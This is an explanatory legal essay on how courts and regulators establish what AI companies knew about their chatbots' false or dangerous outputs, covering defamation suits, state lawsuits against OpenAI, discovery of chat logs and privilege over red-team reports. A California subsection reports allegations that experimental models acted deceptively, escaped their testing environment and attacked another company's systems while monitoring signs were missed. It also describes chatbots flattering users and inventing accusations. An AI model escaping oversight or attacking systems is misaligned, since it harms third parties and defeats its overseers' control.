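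The ruling is less useful to a company whose tests revealed a specific problem. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and the judge relied on that testimony, which Walters did not rebut. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false. A log showing that ChatGPT invented accusations in a third of its answers about lawsuits involving named people would have greatly strengthened his case on fault, though he might still have lost on the other two grounds.

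### Starbuck's warnings to Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had warned the company he was suing. His first suit alleged that Meta's chatbot falsely placed him at the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. According to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise it on political bias, so no court decided what Meta had known.

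He sued Google in Delaware that October, seeking $15 million. The judge's opinion gives this sequence, taking his allegations as true for the purposes of the motion:

- In December 2023, Starbuck posted on X that Google's chatbot Bard was spreading falsehoods about him. A Google employee contacted him the same day.
- In February 2024, Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini. Starbuck complained publicly again, and the employee told him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.
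- On 31 July and 12 August 2025, he wrote to Google, and its legal department received both letters.
- Between 14 August and 17 October 2025, Google's AI produced the 22 statements that he sued over, including invented criminal convictions.

Google does not contend that the statements were true. It replied that Starbuck had misused its tools to produce them and had not named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). A Google spokesman also said that Starbuck's claims mostly concerned Bard errors that the company had addressed in 2023 (PPC Land, *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*).

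In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Unlike Walters, Starbuck alleged that he had told Google about the problem before any of the 22 statements appeared. Adams described one set of facts that would be evidence of actual malice: Starbuck's letters identified the same 22 statements, the letters reached the people responsible for Google's AI, and those people could have acted but didn't.

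Starbuck still has to prove each of those facts. The court had not seen the letters, so it could not tell which falsehoods they covered. He must also prove the state of mind of the people responsible for the publication, and the legal department may not have been responsible for it. Adams would not rule out the department's responsibility before discovery, partly because running an AI product is a team effort. Adams applied Delaware's low standard for complaints, which requires only that success be possible. The ruling allows the case to continue and does not find Google liable.

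The letters could matter most for statements that Google's AI repeated. On four separate days in August, it said that Starbuck had been at the Capitol riot. If the letters had included a denial of this and a responsible person had read them, Google would have known that the later repetitions were false. His complaint lists only one day, in October, on which the AI said that he had shot a man. Google would not have learned from a letter about other invented crimes that this claim was false, but it would have had a strong reason to doubt anything its AI produced about his criminal record.

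The old complaints about Bard are weaker evidence, because they concerned an earlier product and statements that are not part of the suit. Adams still considered them, since Google had merged Bard into Gemini and the two might share a defect. Test results for both versions could show whether they do.

Starbuck also relies on Google's AI having "admitted" that Google deliberately engineered a bias against him. Adams let this stand for now because the AI might conceivably understand its own design. But the admission is poor evidence of Google's purpose, because Starbuck's whole case is that these tools invent facts, and the AI could have invented the admission too. Training records or instructions from staff would be far better evidence of whether anyone engineered such a bias.

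For the refund chatbot, complaints should be considered alongside tests. If a customer writes to the broadband company quoting the false denial and the correct terms, and the chatbot gives the next customer the same answer, the company can no longer rely on its 98% success rate, because it has notice of that particular falsehood, provided the complaint reached someone with the power to correct it.

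### Testers' doubts about the flattering update

Warnings from a company's own staff can be much vaguer than Starbuck's letters. For example, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its flattering April 2025 update was slightly off, as the company disclosed the following month. The update did well on numerical tests and trial users seemed to like it, but none of OpenAI's launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

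The testers' unease proves that OpenAI had a warning, but not that it knew what was wrong, because the testers had not identified flattery as the problem, let alone a particular false or dangerous answer. A claimant could reasonably argue negligence, because OpenAI's behaviour policy already prohibited flattery and the company had no launch test for it. Recklessness would be harder to prove, because the decision-makers may honestly have trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' imprecise feeling. OpenAI's later admission of a mistake reflects what it had learned by then, so it is not evidence of what the company knew at the launch.

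Other plaintiffs make a much more specific allegation about an earlier decision, the release of GPT-4o. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports seven lawsuits alleging that OpenAI released the model despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". A dated message in those words would show that OpenAI knew about a particular danger. But the phrase comes from the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the actual warnings may have been closer to "slightly off".

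### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

In 2026, several American states sued OpenAI over the safety of its products. The alleged falsehoods include the company's claims about safety and testing, so its test records are directly relevant to whether those claims were true.

| Lawsuit | What OpenAI allegedly knew or did | Public claim it allegedly contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June | Cut the safety evaluation of GPT-4o to one week | ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing |
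| Florida, June | Knew that ChatGPT often gives false or dangerous information | ChatGPT is safe and can handle complex tasks |
| Eight states, October | Could foresee harm to teenagers and the public, and undermined safety for profit | ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing |
| California, November | Tested experimental models that it knew to be dangerous, without proper oversight | It tests them under strict control and constant oversight |

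These are allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on whether they are true.

#### Florida

Florida was the first state to sue, and it also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Its complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), gives the most detail about testing. It alleges that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, leaving one week for an evaluation that needed months. It also alleges that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time, and that the team responsible for catastrophic risks later admitted that the process was "squeezed". OpenAI told The Washington Post in 2024 that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

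A shortened test is unusual evidence of knowledge because the company may have learned less from it. If OpenAI shortened its testing, as Florida alleges, it knew how little testing it had done. That would help Florida prove that OpenAI misled people about its testing, but it would be much weaker evidence that anyone knew ChatGPT would give a user a particular piece of dangerous advice.

Florida also alleges that Altman misled colleagues about safety reviews. In December 2022, he allegedly assured the board that a safety panel had approved features of the forthcoming GPT-4 when it had not approved all of them. In 2023, he allegedly told OpenAI's president that the company's lawyers had said another model did not need a review. The general counsel was "confused where sam got that impression", according to the complaint. Approval records and board minutes could confirm or disprove these allegations.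 They would show whether executives knew that reviews were missing, but not what those reviews would have found.

To show that OpenAI knew of a specific danger, Florida cites the company's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes in response to unsafe requests. The report is good evidence that OpenAI knew about the problem but weak evidence of concealment, because OpenAI published it. Florida's better argument is that the company did not repeat the warning where ordinary users would see it. In its complaint, Florida quotes Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and alleges that OpenAI's advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. That allegation is consistent with the finding in *Walters* that OpenAI repeatedly warned users, since a company can include a warning in its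 product and omit it from its advertising.

The version of the model also matters. The complaint links the deaths of Adam Raine and others to GPT-4o and quotes OpenAI's admission that the model's responses had been "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing the update it released in late April 2025, after Raine had died. The admission may help show that GPT-4o was prone to flattery, but it does not describe the version Raine used.

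Florida's announcement of the suit, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. In the complaint, however, the state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes its other allegations "upon information and belief", meaning it believes them but has not confirmed them first-hand. Much of its account of events inside OpenAI comes from news reports, especially a *New Yorker* article, and its factual allegations do not quote any internal evaluation logs. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

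Florida's consumer protection statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and it defines a violation as willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A test report that executives should have read could therefore be enough to show willfulness, even if it would not prove fraud.

#### The eight states

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in October. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their argument that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to gain users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. The states also say the harms were foreseeable and accuse OpenAI of misleading people about its safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to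 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

In December 2025, a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies, demanding stronger safeguards and citing numerous incidents in which chatbots had harmed people. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2025) announced that Iowa had joined. The letter makes it hard for OpenAI to deny that it knew about this type of harm from then on, but a letter to a whole industry is weaker notice of a fault in one product than a complaint about that product. It also cannot show what OpenAI knew when it launched GPT-4o in 2024.

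OpenAI responded that no system can be perfect and that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". In August 2026, before the states sued, it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards around subjects such as suicide. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the lawsuits may date from before that launch. The states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous.

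#### California

The California Attorney General's suit, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, concerns experimental models that broke out of OpenAI's testing environment in July 2026 and attacked another company's systems. It alleges that OpenAI knew these models could behave deceptively and destructively, and that it deliberately removed safeguards while testing them. It also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped.

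Whether the alerts were "ignored" or "missed" could be important, because someone who saw an alert and ignored it knew of the risk and may have been reckless, while someone who never saw it was at most careless. The monitoring records should show which happened. Either would be evidence that OpenAI did not provide the constant oversight it allegedly promised.

OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until the other company told it about the attack. This account might rebut a claim that OpenAI knew of the attack while it was happening, but it is also California's best evidence of poor oversight. Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer. The state makes all its factual allegations on information and belief, and its unfair-competition law does not require it to prove intent.

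### Records that help the company

A log of failures can be a company's best defence if the company fixed the problem, tested the fix and told people about any risk that remained. If the company didn't take those steps, the log is among the most damaging documents it could have, unless a claim of privilege keeps it out of court.

Suppose the broadband company sees the four false refusals, connects the chatbot to its billing records and tests it again. If it runs only 50 new chats and finds no failures, it has learned little. A chatbot that still failed in 2% of chats would pass such a test about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). The company would need 149 clean chats to bring that chance below 5%. It should also write new questions, because engineers may have fixed only the answers to the original ones.

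A retest with one failure in 1,000 chats would be much better evidence. The estimated failure rate would be 0.1%, with a 95% interval extending only to about 0.6%. A manager who launched the chatbot after reading that result could credibly claim to have believed its refund answers. At that rate, the chatbot would still mislead about 1,000 customers in every million, so the company should also give customers an easy way to have a refusal checked.

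The date of a test matters as much as its result. A retest in May cannot show what the manager believed at a launch in March, though it can show that the company acted once it understood the problem. Likewise, the August 2026 safeguards in OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers cannot prove what the company believed when it released earlier versions. The child-safety group Common Sense Media found that some of these safeguards did not work as intended, according to Fortune. OpenAI's own tests before the launch would be the best evidence of whether it had reason to think they worked.

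Disclosure is most persuasive when it is as specific as the company's knowledge. In *Walters*, a general warning that ChatGPT could be wrong was a good defense against a general claim that OpenAI knew it could be wrong. The same kind of warning would be a poor defense for a broadband company that had logged its chatbot's false refund denials. That company should tell customers, beside each refusal, that the chatbot sometimes gets refunds wrong and where to find the terms.

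The broadband company also needs proof of what its warnings said and who saw them. Google argued that its disclaimers defeated Starbuck's claim, but Adams refused to consider them at that stage because she could not tell what they contained, how prominent they were or whether the relevant users had seen them. A dated copy of the chat page, which costs almost nothing to keep, would show most of this for the broadband company.

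## Obtaining the records through discovery and regulators' demands

Most of the records that could show what a company intended or knew are on its own servers or its suppliers'. A plaintiff in a US federal court can demand them through discovery, and regulators can often demand them before anyone sues.

Suppose 100,000 former customers of the broadband company bring a class action for fraud over the refund chatbot. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure entitles them to unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". Relevance is the easier test to meet, since almost anything about how the chatbot answers refund questions would be relevant. The judge decides what is proportional by considering the money and issues at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the cost of producing it outweighs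 the likely benefit.

If 100,000 customers each lost $60, a class action on their behalf would claim $6 million, which could justify paying an expert to examine the chatbot. A customer suing alone over $60 might get the transcript and the system prompt but would struggle to get much else. Many consumer contracts also require arbitration, which usually allows less discovery than a court.

### What to ask for

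A request for "the system prompt" may produce only the current version, and a request for every document about the chatbot invites an objection that it is too broad. The customers would do better with requests like these:

| Request | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|
| Every version of the system prompt from January to June, with the time and author of each edit and any rule that adds text for particular customers | The current prompt may no longer contain the refund instruction, and a stored template may omit lines that software inserts |
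| The training mixture, meaning each fine-tuning dataset and its share of the total, with the reward settings, for every model that served customers | A suspect file matters only if it went into the product |
| Logs of every test that covered refunds, including abandoned runs, and a list of the company's internal names for its tests | Nobody can search for a project without knowing its name |
| Messages in which anyone proposed, questioned or approved the launch or a change to the refund answers | These connect the other records to a person |
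| The model, settings and help pages as they stood on particular dates | An expert needs them to rerun the chatbot |

The fullest public record of a dispute over such requests comes from the copyright suits that The New York Times, other publishers and authors have brought against OpenAI. The publishers have demanded many of the kinds of records that the broadband customers would need, although the suits concern copying and don't require proof that ChatGPT deceived anyone.

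In June 2024, OpenAI included "Giraffe", the name of an internal test, in a list of search terms attached to an email. The publishers in that litigation, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026), allege that Project Giraffe included searches for their articles and that OpenAI did not answer questions about it directly until a witness testified in April 2026. OpenAI had told the court that the Giraffe tool did not work in a way that matched the publishers' request.

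A company usually has 30 days to respond to a request for records, and must state whether it is withholding anything because of an objection. If negotiation fails, the customers can ask the judge to order the company to hand over the records. They can also send written questions and examine a witness the company has prepared to speak for it. In the OpenAI case, the judge ordered a second examination of OpenAI's witness after finding him ill-prepared for the first.

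Written questions can identify the people whose intent or knowledge matters. In October 2026, a magistrate judge, who handles such disputes for the trial judge, ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download or torrent certain pirated book collections, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). With a similar order against the broadband company, the customers would know whose messages to read.

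### Trade secrets and burden

A company may well have trade secrets in its prompts, training data and model, but judges usually just restrict who sees them. Under a typical protective order, only outside lawyers and approved experts can read the most sensitive material, and they can use it only for the lawsuit.

The Times asked for a list of every item in OpenAI's training datasets. OpenAI offered an inspection instead, and the court approved a "sandbox", a tightly controlled set of laptops in one room in San Francisco. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They later told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines.

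The film studios suing the image generator Midjourney obtained better access. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an agreement under which Midjourney must copy all the image and video data used to train five versions of its model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. An expert with such access can repeat a search without the other side's help. A judge might hesitate to order such access to the broadband company's support chats, which contain customers' personal details.

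An objection that a search would be too burdensome is harder to assess because the company knows its own systems best. OpenAI said it compresses old chats and moves them offline, so it could not find every mention of The New York Times without first unpacking billions of conversations. Its witness swore in May 2025 that it had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers allege that his later testimony contradicted this, and that OpenAI had searched one set of logs for the examples in the Times's complaint soon after the newspaper sued. Customers facing a similar objection should ask early what searches the company has already run for its own purposes.

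If the customers have sued only the broadband company, they can demand records that it holds or has a right to obtain. That right depends partly on its contract. They can subpoena the developer for the rest, but the subpoena may fail. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge denies bid by authors and publishers suing Meta* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make OpenAI and Anthropic give evidence to authors and publishers who were suing Meta. The broadband customers would have a stronger argument, because the developer supplied the model that misled them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were Meta's competitors.

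### The order for 20 million chats

The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs so they could measure how often it reproduced their articles. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations and later sought 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million of the tens of billions it had kept, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search those 20 million for the publishers' work and hand over only the matches. In November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026.

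OpenAI's main objection was privacy. OpenAI (2025) argued that removing names does not make a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status less private, and that these users had no chance to object. It also pointed out that the publishers and their expert had estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations related to their work, or between 200 and 1,200 in the sample. Wang had also protected the Times's own chat logs from disclosure. Comparing those logs with users' conversations had some force, although the Times had claimed a reporters' privilege that few ChatGPT users would have.

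According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, Stein found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order together gave users enough protection. OpenAI had relied on a case about secret and possibly illegal wiretaps, but Stein noted that ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. He also found no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

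Both judges considered even the chats with no copied articles relevant, because they could support OpenAI's fair use defence. The same reasoning could help the broadband customers. If the company argues in its defence that its chatbot answers 99% of refund questions correctly, the correct answers become relevant too, and the customers can ask for enough chats to check the figure.

Stein's ruling is a weaker precedent than its scale suggests because he was reviewing Wang's decision under a deferential standard. He found it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Another judge could reasonably order a smaller or filtered sample.

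OpenAI delivered the logs in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per log. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions the next month.

### What a sample can miss

The 20 million chats date from December 2022 to November 2024. Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that they exclude temporary, deleted and enterprise conversations. A company's refund chatbot would normally run on a business service, so a sample drawn this way might contain none of its chats.

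The publishers also allege that OpenAI skewed the sample. OpenAI replaced more than a million of the chosen conversations because they had been deleted and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers argue that these replacements left too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online. In July 2026, they asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample at all, as part of the sanctions motion described in O'Brien and Noveck (2026), *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*.

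OpenAI has relied on the 20 million conversations anyway. It told the court in October that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in them, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers were still waiting for a summary-judgment ruling in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

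A purely random sample of chats could contain too few false refusals to help the broadband customers. Suppose that 1% of all support chats are valid refund requests and the chatbot wrongly refuses 2% of those. A random sample of 10,000 chats would contain, on average, about 100 valid requests and two false refusals, with a 14% chance of containing no false refusals. The customers should instead ask for a large sample of chats that mention refunds or cancellation, and a smaller random sample of the rest to find what the search missed. Filtering of the kind OpenAI proposed would therefore work better for refunds than it did for copyright, provided the customers help choose the search terms.

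### The president's journal and later rulings

In February 2026, just before discovery closed, Wang told OpenAI to clarify what was in a newly alleged store of chat logs, according to Whitford (2026), *OpenAI faces possible expanded ChatGPT log production as US discovery closes*. On 9 March, she ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs and parts of its president's journal.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the 88 million logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Later chats could have made the model look less prone to copying than it once was. In a deception case, the equivalent would be chats from before the company fixed its refund answers.

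An executive's private journal is much more likely than millions of chats to show why the company tolerated a chatbot's false answers, though the chats can establish how often it gave them. Wang issued only a short order and promised her reasons later, so other judges cannot tell from the order alone when a private journal is subject to discovery.

The publishers also asked for OpenAI's evaluations from after the lawsuits began, or at least a list of those it considered privileged. Wang denied the request but left them free to try again. Such evaluations would matter to the broadband customers mainly if the chatbot were still denying refunds when the company ran them.

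### Rerunning a retired model

An expert testing what caused a false answer may have to rerun a model that the developer has since retired. The model's name is not enough to recreate it, because developers sometimes update a model without renaming it.

The expert needs the preserved weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training, and the full text the chatbot received, including the system prompt and any help pages it looked up. The expert also needs the settings, particularly the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. If the developer will not release the weights, it could run the old version on its own computers and let the expert choose the questions.

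Even an exact copy may give different answers to the same question. If the refund chatbot wrongly refuses 2% of valid requests, an expert who submits ten valid requests has an 82% chance of seeing no false refusals (0.98¹⁰). The company could then claim that nobody can reproduce the fault. With 300 requests, that chance falls to about 0.2%. The two sides should agree on the questions and the number of runs before the expert starts, so that neither can stop the test when the results favour it.

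### The Tumbler Ridge chats

Evidence filed in court may become public despite a protective order. In February 2026, an 18-year-old who had used ChatGPT killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, which wanted to keep the shooter's chats sealed. On 3 December, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the release of the chats.

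The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to give specific, compelling reasons for secrecy. The company cited the province's privacy law and the police investigation, but the police had not asked for sealing and the province opposed it. Judge Corley called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because journalists had already published many of the exchanges. She set the release for 8 December and held back conversations about weapons and explosives.

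Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT. That federal law generally bars the services it covers from giving the contents of users' messages to private litigants, even under a subpoena. If it covered chatbots, claimants might have to get chats from the users instead, which could be impossible in a case about many strangers' conversations. Another company could still make a better argument that the Act applies.

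The chats are evidence of how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. They are weaker evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew. The records of the company's decision to ban the shooter's first account in June 2025, eight months before the killings, are probably better evidence of that.

### Investors who have to plead first

The PSLRA halts discovery just when investors who allege securities fraud need facts to support their claim of scienter. A judge can allow discovery of particular material, but only to preserve evidence or prevent undue prejudice. This rule does not apply to the broadband customers, though a judge could still postpone their discovery.

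Plaintiffs usually get around the stay by relying on former employees. The dismissed suit against TELUS shows why those employees' jobs matter, since most of its unnamed witnesses could describe only one division. A tester who remembers when the chatbot failed and which executive received the report would be far more useful than several colleagues who had heard that it was unreliable.

Investors can also use a system card, which is a report that a developer publishes about a model's tests and known faults. If a card describes false refund denials and the developer's chief executive then tells investors that the model never makes them, the investors can quote both statements without discovery. They still have to show that the executive knew what the card said. The developer will reply that the card had already disclosed the fault to the market. The card would be less useful against the broadband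 company, whose managers may never have read it.

Regulators' files can be better evidence, but investors may have to wait until the regulator sues or settles. After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, judges let investors see documents the companies had already given to investigators, partly because producing another copy cost little. Other judges have refused similar requests. Shareholders of a Delaware company can also ask to inspect its records, but a 2025 amendment largely limits inspection to formal documents such as board minutes and presentations. Those documents might show that the directors discussed the chatbot's errors, but would rarely include an engineer's messages.

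### Demands from the FTC and state attorneys general

A regulator can demand documents without first surviving a motion to dismiss. The FTC can send a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers and testimony to anyone it has reason to believe holds material relevant to a possible deceptive practice. The recipient can ask the FTC to narrow the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand. Courts usually do so if the investigation is within the FTC's authority and the request is reasonably relevant and not too vague.

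In July 2023, the FTC sent OpenAI a demand that covered complaints about false statements its products had generated about people. Almost two years later, Walters lost his defamation case, partly for lack of evidence about what OpenAI knew. But FTC investigations are normally confidential, so a claimant like Walters cannot count on seeing a company's answers.

The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law. In September 2025, it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, asking how they tested and monitored chatbots that act as companions. As Sayyed suggests, it could use the same power to collect evidence on steering before finalising its policy.

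State attorneys general have investigative powers of their own. Under the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, the attorney general can send a demand after receiving a complaint through an official website. The act lists what the demand may cover:

- the system's purpose, intended use and benefits
- the type of data used to train it
- its inputs and outputs
- the metrics used to evaluate its performance
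- its known limitations
- monitoring and safeguards after release
- other relevant documents reasonably necessary for the investigation

For several of these items, the company need only provide a "high-level description". Its description of the chatbot's purpose would be weak evidence of intent because the company would write it after the complaint, but it would commit the company to an account that its older records might contradict. The final item is the most useful because the attorney general could use it to request system prompts, reward settings and approval messages. The attorney general has similar powers under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which would cover a false refund denial.

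### The Commission's order to X

Regulators sometimes order a company to keep records before deciding which ones they want. In January 2026, the European Commission told X, the social network that offers Grok, to keep all internal documents and data about the chatbot until the end of the year. The order concerned Grok's production of sexualised images of real people, including children, rather than deception. The Commission opened a formal investigation later that month.

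The order made it much harder for X to explain the documents' disappearance as routine deletion, though it did not give the Commission the documents. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission can demand information from large platforms and fine them for incorrect or misleading replies. The AI Act also lets it request documentation from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself.

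### Disclosure under the EU's product liability rules

People injured by a product often have little access to the manufacturer's records in European courts. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, gives them more access. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products put on the market or into service after that date.

Suppose a health chatbot tells a user that a dangerous dose of medicine is safe, and the user is hospitalised. If the user presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a claimant who received thousands of pages of test logs.

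If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. The same presumption applies if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the user suffered, or if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage. Once the user has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the user shows they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

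None of them concerns intent, because the directive imposes liability without fault. A company whose files contained a memo proving that managers knew about the dangerous answers might therefore refuse disclosure and accept a presumption of defect rather than hand over evidence of fraud.

The directive would not help the refund customers, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data but not purely financial loss. It may also not apply to chatbots, because its explanatory text excludes information from the definition of a product. A company might argue that a false answer is only information, while an injured user would reply that the defect was in the software that produced it.

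In 2025, the Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems in claims based on fault. European customers who allege deceit therefore still depend on national rules, which in many member states give them far less access to a company's internal messages than American discovery would.

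## Privilege claims over safety testing and deleted data

A company that has to hand over its test logs and messages can still withhold any that are privileged. In a fraud case, the withheld records may include the best evidence of what managers knew, because people often call a lawyer as soon as they learn of a problem.

Attorney-client privilege, one of two main protections in American law, covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts. If a tester emails the broadband company's lawyer that the chatbot refused four valid refund claims, the customers may never see the email, but they can ask the tester under oath what the chatbot did.

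Work-product protection covers material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit, even if no lawyer writes it. Courts can order a party to disclose fact work product, such as a table of test results, if the other side has a substantial need for it and can't get an equivalent without undue hardship. They almost never order disclosure of opinion work product, which reveals a lawyer's impressions or theories.

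Neither protection depends on how a document is labeled. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected some of Meta's redactions to notes by an employee who was not a lawyer. The employee had changed an entry's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW", but was only carrying out a business compliance policy.

### Red-team reports commissioned through lawyers

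Suppose the broadband company's law firm hires the red team and receives its report. Many American courts would treat the report as work product only if the company obtained it because of expected litigation and would not otherwise have obtained one in essentially similar form. No court appears to have applied this test to a red-team report on an AI model. The closest analogy is a 2020 ruling about a data breach at the bank Capital One.

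A hacker took data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One in 2019. The security firm Mandiant already had a contract to help the bank with such incidents. After the bank discovered the breach, its law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for much the same work, this time under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant sent its report to the law firm. The report then went to the bank's board, about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant.

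Customers suing the bank asked for the report, and a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to produce it. He accepted that the bank had expected lawsuits but found it had not shown that Mandiant would have written a different report without them. The earlier contract covered the same services, and the bank had classed Mandiant's retainer as a business expense rather than a legal one. A district judge upheld the order.

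The retailer Target had more success claiming privilege after its own data breach because it ran two investigations. One team investigated the breach for ordinary business reasons, while another gathered information for Target's lawyers. In 2015 a judge protected most of the second team's work, partly because the claimants could get the facts from the first team.

Routine testing before a release looks much more like Capital One's report. Developers test new models whether or not anyone is threatening to sue, and their engineers need the results to fix faults. A developer that has publicly promised to test every model would find it especially hard to argue that it tested this one because of a lawsuit. For the refund chatbot, the likely results are:

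| Record | Would it exist without a lawsuit? | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| The usual 200 refund chats before an update | Yes | None |
| The same test, ordered by a law firm and sent to the product team | Yes | Probably none |
| A special test that lawyers design after a customer threatens to sue | Probably not | Work product |
| A lawyer's memo on whether the failures could amount to fraud | Probably not | Attorney-client privilege, and opinion work product if the lawyer expected a lawsuit |
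| The manager's email telling engineers to fix the failures | Yes | None |

Even the results of the special test might not stay secret. If the developer has since retired the model, the customers' inability to repeat the test would help them show a substantial need for the results.

In Australia, a document is privileged only if its dominant purpose was legal. In 2024 an appeal court ruled that Optus had not shown this for Deloitte's report on the telecoms company's 2022 data breach. Optus had announced the review as a way to understand the attack and prevent another. In the European Commission's competition investigations, advice from a company's in-house lawyers is not privileged, so a company would be unwise to rely on privilege for such advice in an investigation under the AI Act.

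### Tests run for the claimants

Work-product protection can also help people who sue AI companies. Before filing *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned ChatGPT about books their clients had written and used some of the answers in the complaint. OpenAI asked for all the prompts and answers, including those that did not support the claim. A magistrate judge agreed with OpenAI in June 2024 because he considered the prompts closer to bare facts than to opinions.

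A district judge reversed this order in August. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024) quotes her finding that the prompts contained "counsel's mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT". She also found that the authors had not given up protection for the rest of the results by using some of them in the complaint.

The music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics initially received similar treatment. In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that the prompts from the publishers' investigation were work product. The publishers had waived protection for the nearly 5,000 pairs of prompts and answers they relied on, but van Keulen refused to extend the waiver to everything else.

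The waiver expanded in December 2025 because the publishers planned to have their investigator and client witnesses testify at trial. These witnesses would say that Claude still produced lyrics after Anthropic had added safeguards, in response to prompts that "anyone could do". According to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026), van Keulen ordered the publishers to hand over every prompt the witnesses had used after the suit began, including those that failed. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) quotes her order to include prompts that lawyers had drafted for the witnesses to use. Prompts that the lawyers had kept to themselves remained protected.

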